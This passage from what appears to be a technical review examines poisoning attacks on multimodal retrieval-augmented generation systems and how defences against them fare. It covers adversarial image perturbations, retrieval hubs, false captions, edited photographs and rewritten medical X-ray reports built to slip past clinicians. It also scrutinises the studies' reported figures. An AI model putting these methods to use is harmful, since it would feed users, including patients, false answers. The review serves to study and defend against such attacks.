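Here T is the caption, X_i is the other material in the generator's context for question q_i, P_rr and P_gen are the reranker's and generator's probabilities, and the three weights λ add up to 1. The refusal is a one-word apology.

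*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) states in the abstract of its ACL version, published in July 2026, that this attack reduces accuracy to 0% with one entry. The detailed results are less uniform. Each cell in the table shows the share of correct answers before and after the attack.

| Reranker | Generator | Reranker sees | MultimodalQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LLaVA | – | 59.2% → 9.6% | 26.0% → 0.4% |
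| LLaVA | LLaVA | Image | 51.2% → 23.2% | 25.0% → 0.6% |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | Image and caption | 56.8% → 18.4% | 26.4% → 0.3% |
| None | Qwen | – | 56.0% → 1.6% | 21.3% → 0.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen | Image | 46.4% → 3.2% | 21.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen | Image and caption | 55.2% → 12.8% | 22.7% → 0.0% |
| LLaVA | Qwen | Image | 49.6% → 47.2% | 20.9% → 11.0% |
| LLaVA | Qwen | Image and caption | 51.2% → 46.4% | 21.7% → 5.8% |

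Accuracy falls to 0.0% in one configuration, on WebQA, where Qwen-VL-Chat is both reranker and generator and captions are included in the reranker's input. The claim of 0% accuracy is nearly right for WebQA when one model does both jobs. It is wrong for MultimodalQA, where between 1.6% and 23.2% of answers remain correct in the same configurations, and more than 46% do when the reranker and generator are different models. Ha and colleagues write in their discussion that the attack reduced correct answers on MultimodalQA to zero with Qwen-VL-Chat, but their results table contradicts this.

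The attack hardly affects MultimodalQA when LLaVA reranks and Qwen-VL-Chat generates, even though the attacker has both models' weights and optimises for this pair. Ha and colleagues suggest that the models' different embedding spaces make the optimisation harder. The five-entry attack still cut accuracy on MultimodalQA from 49.6% to 8.8% against the same pair, because it works by crowding out the genuine entries.

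The choice of weights λ also matters when the attack faces a reranker that sees only images. Ha and colleagues tried 14 combinations on MultimodalQA with Qwen-VL-Chat, and accuracy after the attack ranged from 0.8% to 31.2% with this reranker, compared with 0.8% to 7.2% without a reranker. They describe the attack as insensitive to the weights, but the results support this only for the setting without a reranker.

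On WebQA, the single entry causes most of its damage during generation. True recall stays between 42% and 60%, so a genuine entry is often in the context, but the generator still outputs an apology. This part of the attack requires the generator's weights, which operators of private generators do not release.

### Hubs

A hub is a point that lies among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. Hubs occur naturally in high-dimensional spaces, and the global poison is an artificial one. Its objective covers all the questions in the task, so the results do not show whether it would also work on questions the attacker had never seen.

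Zhang and colleagues tested this in their work on hubs, though only for retrieval. They drew 100 captions at random from the 25,000 that served as queries, computed their centre and perturbed one ordinary picture towards it, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. With ImageBind, the picture ranked first among 5,000 images for an average of 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Using more than 100 queries barely improved the attack, so an attacker needs only a small sample of what users ask. A hub built from a different dataset, one of video descriptions, still ranked first for 35.8% of the queries.

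One hub takes one place in the results, so a single global entry does more harm to retrieval in a system that reads one entry than in one that reads several. In the same experiment, the hub cut the share of captions whose true picture ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the true picture in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

An operator can detect hubs by running a sample of queries against the knowledge base and flagging entries that are retrieved unusually often. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* with ten hubs planted among about 5,000 images. Nine of the hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious entries, and all ten ranked in the top twenty. Querybank normalisation instead lowers the score of any entry that is also close to many queries in a stored sample. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the share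 of queries for which the hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0.0%.

Normalisation and the detector both have trouble with hubs aimed at a single topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and made hubs for individual clusters. Such a hub ranked first for every caption in its cluster, and still did so for 95.3% of them after normalisation. When Habler and colleagues planted ten topic hubs alongside fifteen harmless general ones, the harmless ones filled all the top places in the detector's list. The detector found every topic hub once they restricted the search to queries on the right topic, but an operator may not know which topic to check. Habler and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

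### Transfer between retrievers

Ha and colleagues also tested whether an image optimised against one encoder works on another, by adding localised poisons made against CLIP to systems that search with OpenCLIP or SigLIP. With OpenCLIP and no reranker, poison recall on MultimodalQA was 52.8%, down from 88.8% with CLIP, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 32.8% of the questions. With a reranker that read captions, that figure was 46.4%, almost the same as with CLIP.

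Much of this success comes from the black-box entries themselves. Without the perturbation, they already had a poison recall of 44.8% with OpenCLIP and no reranker, so the perturbation added 8 points there, compared with 53 on CLIP. With captions by Mistral-7B, it added far more, raising poison recall on OpenCLIP from 24.8% to 69.6%. A perturbation can therefore transfer from one CLIP-type model to another, but the size of the effect is hard to predict.

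Global poisons transfer less well. When Ha and colleagues passed them through a different encoder, their embeddings shifted substantially. Unlike a localised poison, which still shows its subject whichever encoder is used, a picture made from noise has no subject. Zhang and colleagues' hubs also depended on the encoder. They optimised the hubs against three models at once and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 76% of queries on ImageBind and on OpenCLIP with a transformer architecture, which share the same core image encoder, but for 0.2% or less on the other two models, whose architectures differ. Since many systems use one of a few popular public encoders, an attacker may often be able to guess one that is similar enough.

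### Pages of documents

Visual-document retrieval also answers text questions from images, but its entries are page images without captions, so a single image has to meet both the retrieval and the generation condition. The white-box attack in *One Pic is All it Takes* changes the pixel values of one page by at most 8 out of 255. In the targeted version, the objective also pushes the page away from all other questions to keep it out of unrelated results.

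The 2025 preprint tested the universal version on a collection of 1,000 pages, with 20 questions held back for evaluation. With CLIP as the retriever, the poisoned page ranked first for all 20. With ColPali and GME, two newer models suited to document retrieval, it never ranked first. Retrieval was the obstacle, since in nearly every combination the generators repeated the attacker's refusal word for word when the poisoned page was their only context.

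The difference may lie in the gap between images and texts. In two-dimensional projections of the embeddings, CLIP's questions form a cluster apart from its pages, while those of ColPali and GME are mixed in among the pages, with no central spot close to all questions. ColPali also measures similarity in another way. It keeps a separate vector for each piece of the question and of the page, and computes

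$$S(q,I)=\sum_i\max_j\ \langle q_i,p_j\rangle ,$$

where the q_i are the question's vectors and the p_j the page's. To score well for every question, a page would need a good match for every word that users might type. Replacing this measure with simpler ones showed that it accounts for part of ColPali's robustness.

Both newer models were vulnerable to narrower attacks. A page optimised for five related questions ranked first for all five with ColPali and for three with GME. However, with ColPali the generator usually did not give the attacker's answer, so the attack met only the retrieval condition.

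In the black-box tests, universal pages optimised for one retriever never ranked first with another. This is consistent with the final 2026 version of *One Pic is All it Takes*, which reports robustness to such attacks. Perturbed pages aimed at one question did not transfer either. But when the attacker had GPT-4o produce a page for that question, all three retrievers ranked it first and the generators' answers were close to the one the attacker wanted. The preprint tried this on a single question, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

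## MM-MEPA and Vis-Poison, attacks without a pixel perturbation

Most attacks described so far use an adversarial perturbation to bring a picture closer to the query. Two attacks from 2026 do not use one. MM-MEPA (multimodal metadata poisoning attack, March 2026) attaches false text to a genuine picture. Vis-Poison (August 2026) edits a picture so that it shows something false and leaves all text unchanged. In both, the search returns the poisoned entry because the entry really is about the subject of the question.

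### False text on a genuine picture

A shop or news archive may control its pictures closely but let sellers, staff or volunteers write the captions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, assume an attacker with this kind of access, who can add entries or rewrite the text of existing ones but cannot alter a picture. Their attack, MM-MEPA, targets retrievers that score an entry by both its image and its text:

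$$\mathrm{score}(q,I,T)=\alpha\,\langle q,v\rangle+(1-\alpha)\,\langle q,t\rangle .$$

Here q is the question's vector, v the image's, t the text's, and α a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the question, its original caption 0.70 and a false caption 0.80. With α = 0.5, the original entry scores 0.50 and a copy with the false caption scores 0.55. The image adds the same amount to both scores, so the entry whose caption is closer to the question ranks higher.

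A false caption can easily match a question more closely than the other captions do. In one of Edemacu and Shokri's examples, a user asks what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the attacker's caption says they are studs. The other captions do not mention earrings, so the false one is the closer match. It therefore meets both the retrieval and generation conditions.

The attacker also wants the text to fit the picture, in case the operator runs a consistency check. With f_T for the text encoder, the objective is

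$$\max_{T}\ \langle q,f_T(T)\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle v,f_T(T)\rangle\ge\tau ,$$

where τ is the lowest acceptable similarity between image and text. PGD does not work here, because the result has to be a readable sentence. Instead, a language model writes several candidate captions that contain the false answer. The attacker discards those below τ and keeps the remaining one that is closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri describe the attack as black-box, but this selection requires an encoder, so an attacker without the retriever's weights would have to use a surrogate.

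MM-MEPA was tested on 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, with one poisoned caption per question. The generator read one retrieved entry for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA, each with its caption. The tests used four retrievers and two generators, which date from 2021 to 2023.

| Questions | Retriever | Genuine entry retrieved, clean store | Poisoned caption retrieved | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
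|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA | FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
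| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The attack success rate of up to 91% in the abstract comes from SigLIP with BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA. In that set-up, the retriever found the right entry for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. With the other three retrievers, success rates on the same questions are 37 to 53%. Edemacu and Shokri link SigLIP's extreme vulnerability to its weak retrieval of genuine entries. However, its retrieval is just as weak on WebQA, where it is the least vulnerable of the four.

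The success rates are probably somewhat too high as well. An attack counts as successful if the system's answer appears anywhere in the poisoned caption, even if it is not the false answer the attacker intended. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, the success rate is higher than the share of questions for which the search returned the poisoned caption. Part of this gap may come from different denominators, since the success rates fit a total of 202 questions and the retrieval rates a total of 230. On those totals, there were 101 successes but only 93 retrieved poisoned captions, so at least eight successes were not caused by the attack. Edemacu and Shokri do not report how often an unattacked system's answers would pass the same test.

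The loss of correct answers does not depend on this rule. On MultimodalQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 27 percentage points. On WebQA, it fell by 30 to 33 points with every retriever except SigLIP. With CLIP and LLaVA, WebQA accuracy fell from 38.3% to 7.9%, even though the search still returned at least one genuine picture for 52.8% of those questions. Retrieving a genuine entry alongside the poisoned one therefore gave little protection, although Ha and colleagues had suggested that a genuine entry lets the generator recover.

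### The text-only control in MM-PoisonRAG

Ha and colleagues concluded that poisoning the text alone is not enough against multimodal RAG. As a control for their localised attack, they attached false captions to four kinds of picture and added these entries to the MultimodalQA store. Each table cell gives the share of questions for which the poisoned entry reached the generator, followed by the share that received the attacker's answer.

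| Picture with the false caption | No reranker | Reranker sees image | Reranker sees image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 43.2% / 4.8% | 38.4% / 7.2% | 28.0% / 4.8% |
| Blank picture | 0.0% / 4.8% | 0.0% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 6.4% |
| Original with random noise | 0.0% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 8.8% |
| Unrelated photograph | 0.0% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 8.8% |

No poisoned entry reached the generator in the lower three rows, so they show how often the system gives the attacker's answer by mistake: for 4.8 to 9.6% of the questions. False captions on original pictures led to the attacker's answer no more often, at 4.8 to 7.2%, or six to nine questions out of 125. Even when these captions reached the generator, they had no measurable effect on its answers.

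Without a reranker, false captions on original pictures cut the recall of genuine entries from 83.2% to 48.0% in Ha and colleagues' own figures, even though they write that text-only poisoning caused no degradation in retrieval or generation. Recall fell because the false and genuine entries share a picture, so an image-only retriever gives them the same score and their order is close to random.

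### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences between the retrievers explain only part of the disagreement. Ha and colleagues use an image-only retriever (α = 1 in the formula above), so no caption can raise the score of a blank or unrelated picture. In a retriever that also scores the text, the caption can determine the ranking.

For the original pictures, though, retrieval was almost the same in both studies. With CLIP and no reranker, the poisoned caption reached the generator for 43.2% of questions in Ha and colleagues' control and 40.4% in Edemacu and Shokri's MM-MEPA test. Both studies then used a LLaVA model to write the answer. Accuracy fell by 18.3 points in the MM-MEPA test but rose from 59.2% to 60.0% in the control. The main difference must therefore arise after retrieval.

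The generator's input is the most likely explanation. Edemacu and Shokri say that their generators received both the captions and the pictures. Ha and colleagues also describe the retrieved context as image-text pairs, but their results suggest that their generator either received no captions or did not use them. Their black-box attack, in which a generated picture matched the false caption, succeeded far more often than the control, so the false answer evidently came from the picture.

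The wording of the captions may also matter. Ha and colleagues had a language model write each caption before its picture existed, whereas Edemacu and Shokri used captions written to fit the genuine picture and selected for similarity to the question. Better captions could explain why the effect was stronger in the MM-MEPA tests, but probably not why the control showed no effect at all.

The choice of questions should have had the opposite effect. Ha and colleagues removed those that their models could answer without retrieval, which should have made the generators depend more on what they retrieved. Running the same captions with and without the text in the generator's prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the input, but neither group did this.

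Zhang and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to Edemacu and Shokri's in their benchmark of RAG poisoning. They used 50 image-and-text queries on the InfoSeek store from *Poisoned-MRAG*. Each poisoned entry contained the user's own photograph, as in that paper's dirty-label attack, and text from an adapted text-only attack. They found the system vulnerable and attribute this partly to weak alignment between images and texts. An attacker can keep the image fixed and change only the text, which turns the task into an ordinary text attack.

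This is easier on InfoSeek because its questions ask about facts that the picture does not show. A photograph of a building does not show who founded it, so it cannot contradict a caption that names the wrong founder. Many MultimodalQA questions ask about something in the picture, so a generator that processes the picture could detect the error. The benchmark's conclusion also holds only if the generator receives the text. If an operator passes on only the pictures, a false caption can help an entry to be retrieved but cannot give the generator a false answer.

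### False evidence in the picture

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed for systems of that kind. It assumes that the attacker can add one picture per question but cannot control its caption or access the system's models. In one example, a user asks about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. The downspouts are red, but the attacker takes a genuine photograph of the pub, changes them to black and publishes the result.

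The attack uses three models in turn. A vision-language model, the planner, takes the question, the false answer and a genuine picture, and works out the smallest edit that would make the false answer true. An image-editing model then makes the edit. A vision-language model acting as verifier checks whether the edited picture clearly supports the false answer. If it does not, the verifier's feedback can go back to the planner for another attempt. Liang and colleagues used open models for all three roles and ran them on a single consumer graphics card. With one attempt per question, they obtained usable pictures for 4,416 of 6,046 WebQA questions (73%).

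The experiments tested two retrieval pipelines. In the first, a vision-language model writes a caption for each stored picture, and the search compares the question with these captions. In the second, the search compares the question directly with the pictures in a shared embedding space, as CLIP does. In both, the generator receives only the top-ranked picture.

Editing one detail of a picture barely affects either search. A captioning model works without the question, so it describes the pub and seldom mentions its downspouts. In the shared embedding space, the edited picture stays close to the original. In a sample of 180 pairs, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original and edited pictures was below 0.2 for 88.3% of pairs in the first pipeline and 98.9% in the second. The altered detail matters only when the generator uses it to answer the question.

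### How often Vis-Poison works

For the main tests, Liang and colleagues selected 1,260 edited pictures, 140 for each of nine types of edit, and added them to stores of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. They tested the caption pipeline with one text-embedding model and nine captioning models, and the other pipeline with three multimodal embedding models. The six generators, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are much newer than those in the MM-MEPA tests. The ranges below cover all combinations for the stores of 30,000.

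| Search compares the question with | Store | Edited picture ranked first | Attacker's answer, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.16–58.89% |
| Captions | Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 47.06–65.40% |
| Pictures | COCO | 66.75–84.05% | 45.63–61.19% |
| Pictures | Flickr30k | 70.87–87.70% | 48.10–63.89% |

These rates cover only pictures that the verifier accepted. In a separate test with 180 attempted edits, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of the 134 accepted pictures but for 60.0% of all 180. An attacker who can run the verifier will discard the failures, so the higher rate applies to the pictures they would publish. The lower rate better estimates the share of questions an attacker could successfully target with one attempt each.

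The stores also made the poisoned pictures easier to retrieve. WebQA asks about particular buildings, birds and paintings, while COCO and Flickr30k mostly show everyday scenes. Liang and colleagues do not describe adding the genuine source pictures to the store, so the edited photograph of the pub was apparently the only photograph of that pub there. If the original had been included, the two would have had almost the same score, as in Ha and colleagues' control. When the generator received three pictures instead of one, the share of attacker's answers fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%, but for the same reason the two extra pictures were probably irrelevant and could not contradict the false one.

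Once the generator had the edited picture, the attack's success depended on the type of edit. Averaged over the six generators, the attack succeeded for 86.9% of colour changes and 83.0% of replaced objects, but only 58.0% of changes in number and 53.9% of changes in layout.

Liang and colleagues also asked each question without any picture. When a generator answered correctly this way, the edited picture changed its answer to the attacker's in 62.4% of cases on average. They interpret this as false visual evidence overriding the model's existing knowledge. However, some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars, so a correct answer may have been a guess. The prompt also told the generator to answer on the basis of the retrieved picture, so the result may overstate how readily a model with a more cautious prompt would give up a correct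 answer.

### Forged similarity and real relevance

A perturbed picture's similarity to the query comes partly from its visible content and partly from the perturbation. In Liu and colleagues' clean-label test, a defence that cancelled the perturbation would lower a typical poisoned entry's similarity from 0.97 to about 0.78, just below that of the genuine entries in their example. A retriever that responded only to visible content would not register the similarity added by the perturbation.

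MM-MEPA and Vis-Poison use entries that are relevant to the question but contain a false statement or a false detail, so they do not forge similarity in this sense. Vis-Poison does change pixels, but the change is visible and alters what the picture shows. A more robust encoder would still represent the image as a photograph of the right pub, and the generator would still detect black downspouts. A defence that removes only the effect of perturbations would therefore not stop either attack.

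| Attack | What brings the entry to the top | What is left without the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye | Perturbation | An ordinary picture, usually less similar to the query |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | Perturbation of a related picture | A related picture with a false text |
| MM-PoisonRAG, localised with retriever access | Relevant content and perturbation | The black-box version of the attack |
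| Poisoned-MRAG, copied photograph | A picture identical to the query's | The whole attack |
| MM-MEPA | A text on the subject of the question | The whole attack |
| Vis-Poison | A picture of the right subject | The whole attack |

The boundary is less sharp for MM-MEPA than for Vis-Poison, because the attacker selects the caption for its similarity to the question. An operator could give captions less weight or lower the scores of those that closely echo a question. But a genuine caption that answers the question directly would be just as similar to it, and would drop out of the results too. With Vis-Poison, the retriever would have to choose between two nearly identical photographs of the same pub, and nothing in the question indicates which colour is right. Other photographs of the pub could show which is right, if the store has any.

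## Filters and detectors applied to suspicious entries

An operator who cannot keep poisoned entries out of the knowledge base can try to recognise them. Most checks compute a score for each entry, such as the similarity between its image and caption, and discard entries on the wrong side of a threshold. This works if poisoned and genuine entries usually get different scores. Researchers took many of these checks from text-only RAG or computer vision and tried them on the attacks described earlier.

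### The cost of false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine entries that the same cut-off discards. Suppose a check discards 5% of genuine entries and the system retrieves five entries per query. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five survive is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, so about 23% of clean queries lose at least one entry.

| Entries retrieved | Queries losing at least one, at 5% per entry | At 1% per entry |
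|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |

A filter's errors are probably correlated, because entries retrieved for the same query resemble one another. A filter that wrongly removes one entry will often remove similar ones too, so the errors affect fewer queries than if they were independent, but some queries lose several entries at once. Losing one of five retrieved entries may do no harm if another contains the answer.

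A different problem with screening the whole store is that poisoned entries are rare. Fifty targeted questions with five poisoned pairs each would add 250 entries to the InfoSeek store of 481,782. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the check would flag about 24,000 genuine entries. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in a hundred flagged entries would be poisoned, which would make reviewing them by hand impractical.

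### Rewording the question

Query paraphrasing uses a language model to reword the question before the search, rather than testing the entries. It relies on the assumption that a poisoned entry fits only the original wording. This was plausible for all three groups that tested the defence, because they used poison written or optimised for particular questions.

Ha and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each question, then searched with one picked at random. *Poisoned-MRAG* used five rewordings by GPT-4 and left the user's photograph unchanged. The table shows the share of questions that received the attacker's answer. The MM-PoisonRAG rows are for a reranker that reads captions, and the MM-MEPA rows are for CLIP with LLaVA.

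| Attack | Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG, localised, black-box | MultimodalQA | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, localised, retriever access | MultimodalQA | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | InfoSeek | 94% | 74% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | OVEN | 88% | 87% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | InfoSeek | 98% | 95% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | OVEN | 96% | 95% |
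| MM-MEPA | MultimodalQA | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| MM-MEPA | WebQA | 52.4% | 49.9% |

Rewording mostly fails because a good text encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning. Retrieval depends on this property, which helps poisoned entries as much as genuine ones.

The drop from 94% to 74% occurs because each poisoned text in *Poisoned-MRAG* begins with an exact copy of the target question, and rewording breaks that match. Leaving the copied question out of the clean-label entries lowered the paper's measure of poison retrieval from 97% to 42% on InfoSeek, but only from 95% to 71% on OVEN. Dirty-label entries still contain the user's own photograph, which rewording does not affect.

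Rewording can also lose details of the question. In the MM-MEPA tests by Edemacu and Shokri, the poisoned system with CLIP and BLIP-2 correctly answered 31.3% of the original MultimodalQA questions and 27.4% of the reworded ones.

### Perplexity and feature squeezing

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens w₁ to w_n, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

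If a language model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Some attacks on language models use strings of optimised tokens that read as gibberish and have a very high perplexity. In most multimodal attacks, a language model writes the poisoned captions, so they are fluent.

Feature squeezing tests an image for adversarial perturbations by simplifying it, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of brightness levels, and measuring how much a model's prediction changes. The prediction should stay nearly the same for an ordinary image and change more for an adversarial one, because adversarial perturbations depend on fine pixel patterns that the simplification disturbs.

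Ha and colleagues first set each cut-off to the highest value among clean cases. This guarantees no false alarms on those cases, but a single outlier can make the cut-off too high for poisoned entries to exceed. Neither detector caught any poison at these cut-offs. They then lowered the cut-offs to the average for clean cases. The first two columns of figures below show the results with these lower cut-offs and no reranker, and the other two come from a later test with cut-offs set for 5% false alarms.

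| Cases | Perplexity, average cut-off | Feature squeezing, average cut-off | Image-caption similarity, 5% | Combined detector, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.8% | 44.8% | 5% by design | 5% by design |
| Localised, black-box | 32.8% | 44.8% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Localised, retriever access | 29.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Global, retriever access | 25.6% | 48.0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Global, access to all models | 24.8% | 49.0% | 0% | 4.0% |

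With the average cut-off, perplexity flagged clean cases at least as often as poisoned ones. Feature squeezing did little better, even though the global attack uses pictures that look like noise to a person. The clean and black-box rows are identical for both detectors, and also in the two set-ups with a reranker. Separate measurements rarely match so exactly, so one of these rows may be a reporting error. Even without it, the other rows show that both detectors do poorly at telling poisoned cases from clean ones.

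The perplexity test was also unsuited to filtering entries, because Ha and colleagues computed perplexity from the system's answer rather than from the entries. It could hardly have detected false answers either, since "five" is as fluent an answer as "three".

The combined detector flags a case if the text has high perplexity or if feature squeezing indicates a perturbation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagging cases at random would catch 5% of the poison. The detector caught less than that for the global attacks, at 3.2% and 4.0%. It caught 10.4% for the black-box attack, which is 13 cases if that figure refers to the 125 MultimodalQA questions, compared with about six expected by chance. The detector probably does better than chance here, but it still misses almost 90% of the poison.

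### Agreement between image and caption

A consistency check discards entries whose image and caption have dissimilar embeddings. Builders of large image-text datasets routinely use such checks to remove pictures with the wrong captions. A false caption on an unrelated picture should also fail the check.

Ha and colleagues calibrated this check on more than 50,000 genuine samples, and it caught none of their poisoned entries. Since 5% of genuine entries fail the check, this suggests that the poisoned images and captions match better than many genuine ones. In the localised attack, an image generator created the image from the caption. In the global attack, the optimisation moves the image into the region of the embedding space where texts lie, which also brings it close to its caption.

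The global images may therefore be unusually close to texts of any kind. A second cut-off that discards entries with suspiciously high similarity might catch them, but Ha and colleagues tested only the lower cut-off.

MM-MEPA includes the image-caption consistency check in its objective, so the attacker rejects any false caption that matches the genuine picture too poorly. Edemacu and Shokri compared how closely clean and poisoned captions matched their images under four retrievers, and found that the two distributions of similarity scores largely overlapped. They did not calculate detection and false-alarm rates from this overlap, but a cut-off cannot separate two groups whose scores overlap this much.

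These results give little evidence of how well the consistency check detects the poison it suits best, a false text attached to an unrelated picture. *Poisoned-MRAG* did not include such a check among its four defences, although the images and texts in its dirty-label entries need not match.

### Duplicates, purification and single-modality search

*Poisoned-MRAG* tested defences on both versions of its attack, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as the generator. Duplicate removal computes a hash of every image file, which is a short code that is the same for identical files, and deletes files whose hash repeats. Image purification removes fine pixel patterns with a linear transformation, then restores the picture's content with a diffusion model. The remaining three defences change the search to use only the image, only the text, or both in separate searches whose results the system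 merges.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's, before and after each defence. The first three rows come from 50 queries per dataset and the last three from 20, so one query changes a figure by 2 points in the first three rows and 5 points in the last three.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean-label | Dirty-label | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
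| Duplicate removal | InfoSeek | 94% → 94% | 98% → 54% | – |
| Duplicate removal | OVEN | 88% → 88% | 96% → 78% | – |
| Purification | OVEN | 88% → 22% | 96% → 92% | 82% → 70% |
| Image-only search | InfoSeek | 95% → 60% | 100% → 85% | 95% → 35% |
| Text-only search | InfoSeek | 95% → 75% | 100% → 40% | 95% → 15% |
| Separate searches, merged | InfoSeek | 95% → 65% | 100% → 85% | 95% → 60% |

Duplicate removal weakens only the dirty-label version, because its five entries for a query all contain the same photograph. In the clean-label version, every picture is slightly different, and changing one pixel is enough to change the hash used to find duplicates.

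The check leaves one copy of the dirty-label photograph in the store. Each query retrieves three entries, and poisoned entries still filled 33% of those places on both datasets, so the remaining copy was retrieved for practically every query. The attack succeeded on 54% of InfoSeek queries and 78% of OVEN queries, despite the two other entries in the context.

Purification, by contrast, works mainly against the clean-label version, because it removes most of the perturbation that version depends on. The dirty-label version uses a copied photograph, which needs no perturbation. Purification cut the retrieval rate of the copied photographs by about 27 points, probably because a purified copy no longer matches the user's photograph exactly, but the share of responses that gave the attacker's answer fell by only 4 points.

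Purifying the 335,135 images in the OVEN store took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, which *Poisoned-MRAG* considers impractical for large deployments. This is about one second of GPU time per image, and the operator has to purify each entry only once. The loss of accuracy may be a bigger problem, since the defended system answers 12% fewer of all queries correctly even without an attack. The test also used perturbations that the attacker had not optimised to survive purification.

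Changing the search reduced accuracy even more. With text-only search, the system answered only 15% of clean InfoSeek queries correctly, because many of the questions make little sense without the photograph. Merging the two searches reduced accuracy less, but 85% of the dirty-label attacks still succeeded.

### Forgery detection and caption fact-checking

In Vis-Poison, the attacker visibly edits one detail of a genuine photograph. Forgery detectors and text-based fact checks seem better matched to this attack than purification and consistency checks, which do not suit it. A forgery detector looks for traces of editing in the pixels, such as noise that differs between one region and the rest of the picture. A text-based fact check examines the caption the system generates for the picture and rejects false statements.

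Liang and colleagues tested a forgery detector and a text check on 180 samples. The forgery detector blocked seven (3.89%) and the text check blocked 41 (22.78%). A detector that discarded 5% of pictures at random would have blocked about nine, so the forgery detector did no better than chance would at that false-alarm rate. A possible reason is that an image-editing model regenerates the whole picture, which may leave no clear boundary around the altered part.

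The text check examines only the caption, which seldom mentions the altered detail. Even when it does, the check needs a reliable source for something as minor as the colour of one pub's downspouts.

### M3Att and typical-looking medical entries

The attacks tested so far aim at known questions or use conspicuous noise. M3Att, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, requires no knowledge of individual queries and makes its entries look like others in the store. It targets medical systems that search with an image, such as a chest X-ray, and give the generator the reports attached to similar images.

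Chest X-rays resemble one another much more than holiday photographs do. This makes the attack harder because many genuine entries lie close to any query, but it also helps the attacker because a small number of positions in the embedding space can cover most of the queries doctors will submit.

The attacker needs a sample of images from the same distribution as the store. An algorithm sorts their embeddings into 40 clusters, and the average of the 50 images nearest to each cluster's centre becomes a target μ_c. For each target, the attacker takes a few similar images from a separate pool, tries ten PGD steps on each and keeps the most promising one. With f for the image encoder and x₀ for the chosen picture, the full optimisation is

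$$\max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le 16/255}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,\mu_c\big).$$

This resembles the class version of PoisonedEye, but it uses clusters found by an algorithm instead of classes chosen by the attacker. The perturbed picture works as a trigger for many unknown queries. The attack adds one entry per cluster, 40 in all, which is less than 1% of the store in every experiment.

Yang and colleagues also describe a version for attackers who don't have the encoder's weights. It changes the picture slightly in random directions, measures whether the similarity to the target rises or falls, and estimates the gradient from the differences. The attacker still needs embeddings or similarity scores from a retriever. One picture takes about 4.4 minutes to produce.

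Yang and colleagues argue that a model with considerable medical knowledge may correct or reject an obvious error, so the M3Att attack exploits matters on which doctors can reasonably differ. A language model rewrites a genuine report in the same clinical style. It may change the severity of a finding, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on the image and is about as common, or alter the urgency of the recommended follow-up. The altered findings and recommendations are consistent with one another.

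Two doctoral candidates in medicine tried to find poisoned reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 score was 0.087 when the pool held two poisoned reports and 0.486 when it held 20. F1 combines the share of poisoned reports found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned. Yang and colleagues take the low scores as evidence of stealth, but the first score is lower partly because the pool held so little poison. A reader who found one of the two poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 20 genuine ones would score 0.087. Flagging every text would give only 0.02, so the readers had some ability to tell poisoned reports from genuine ones.

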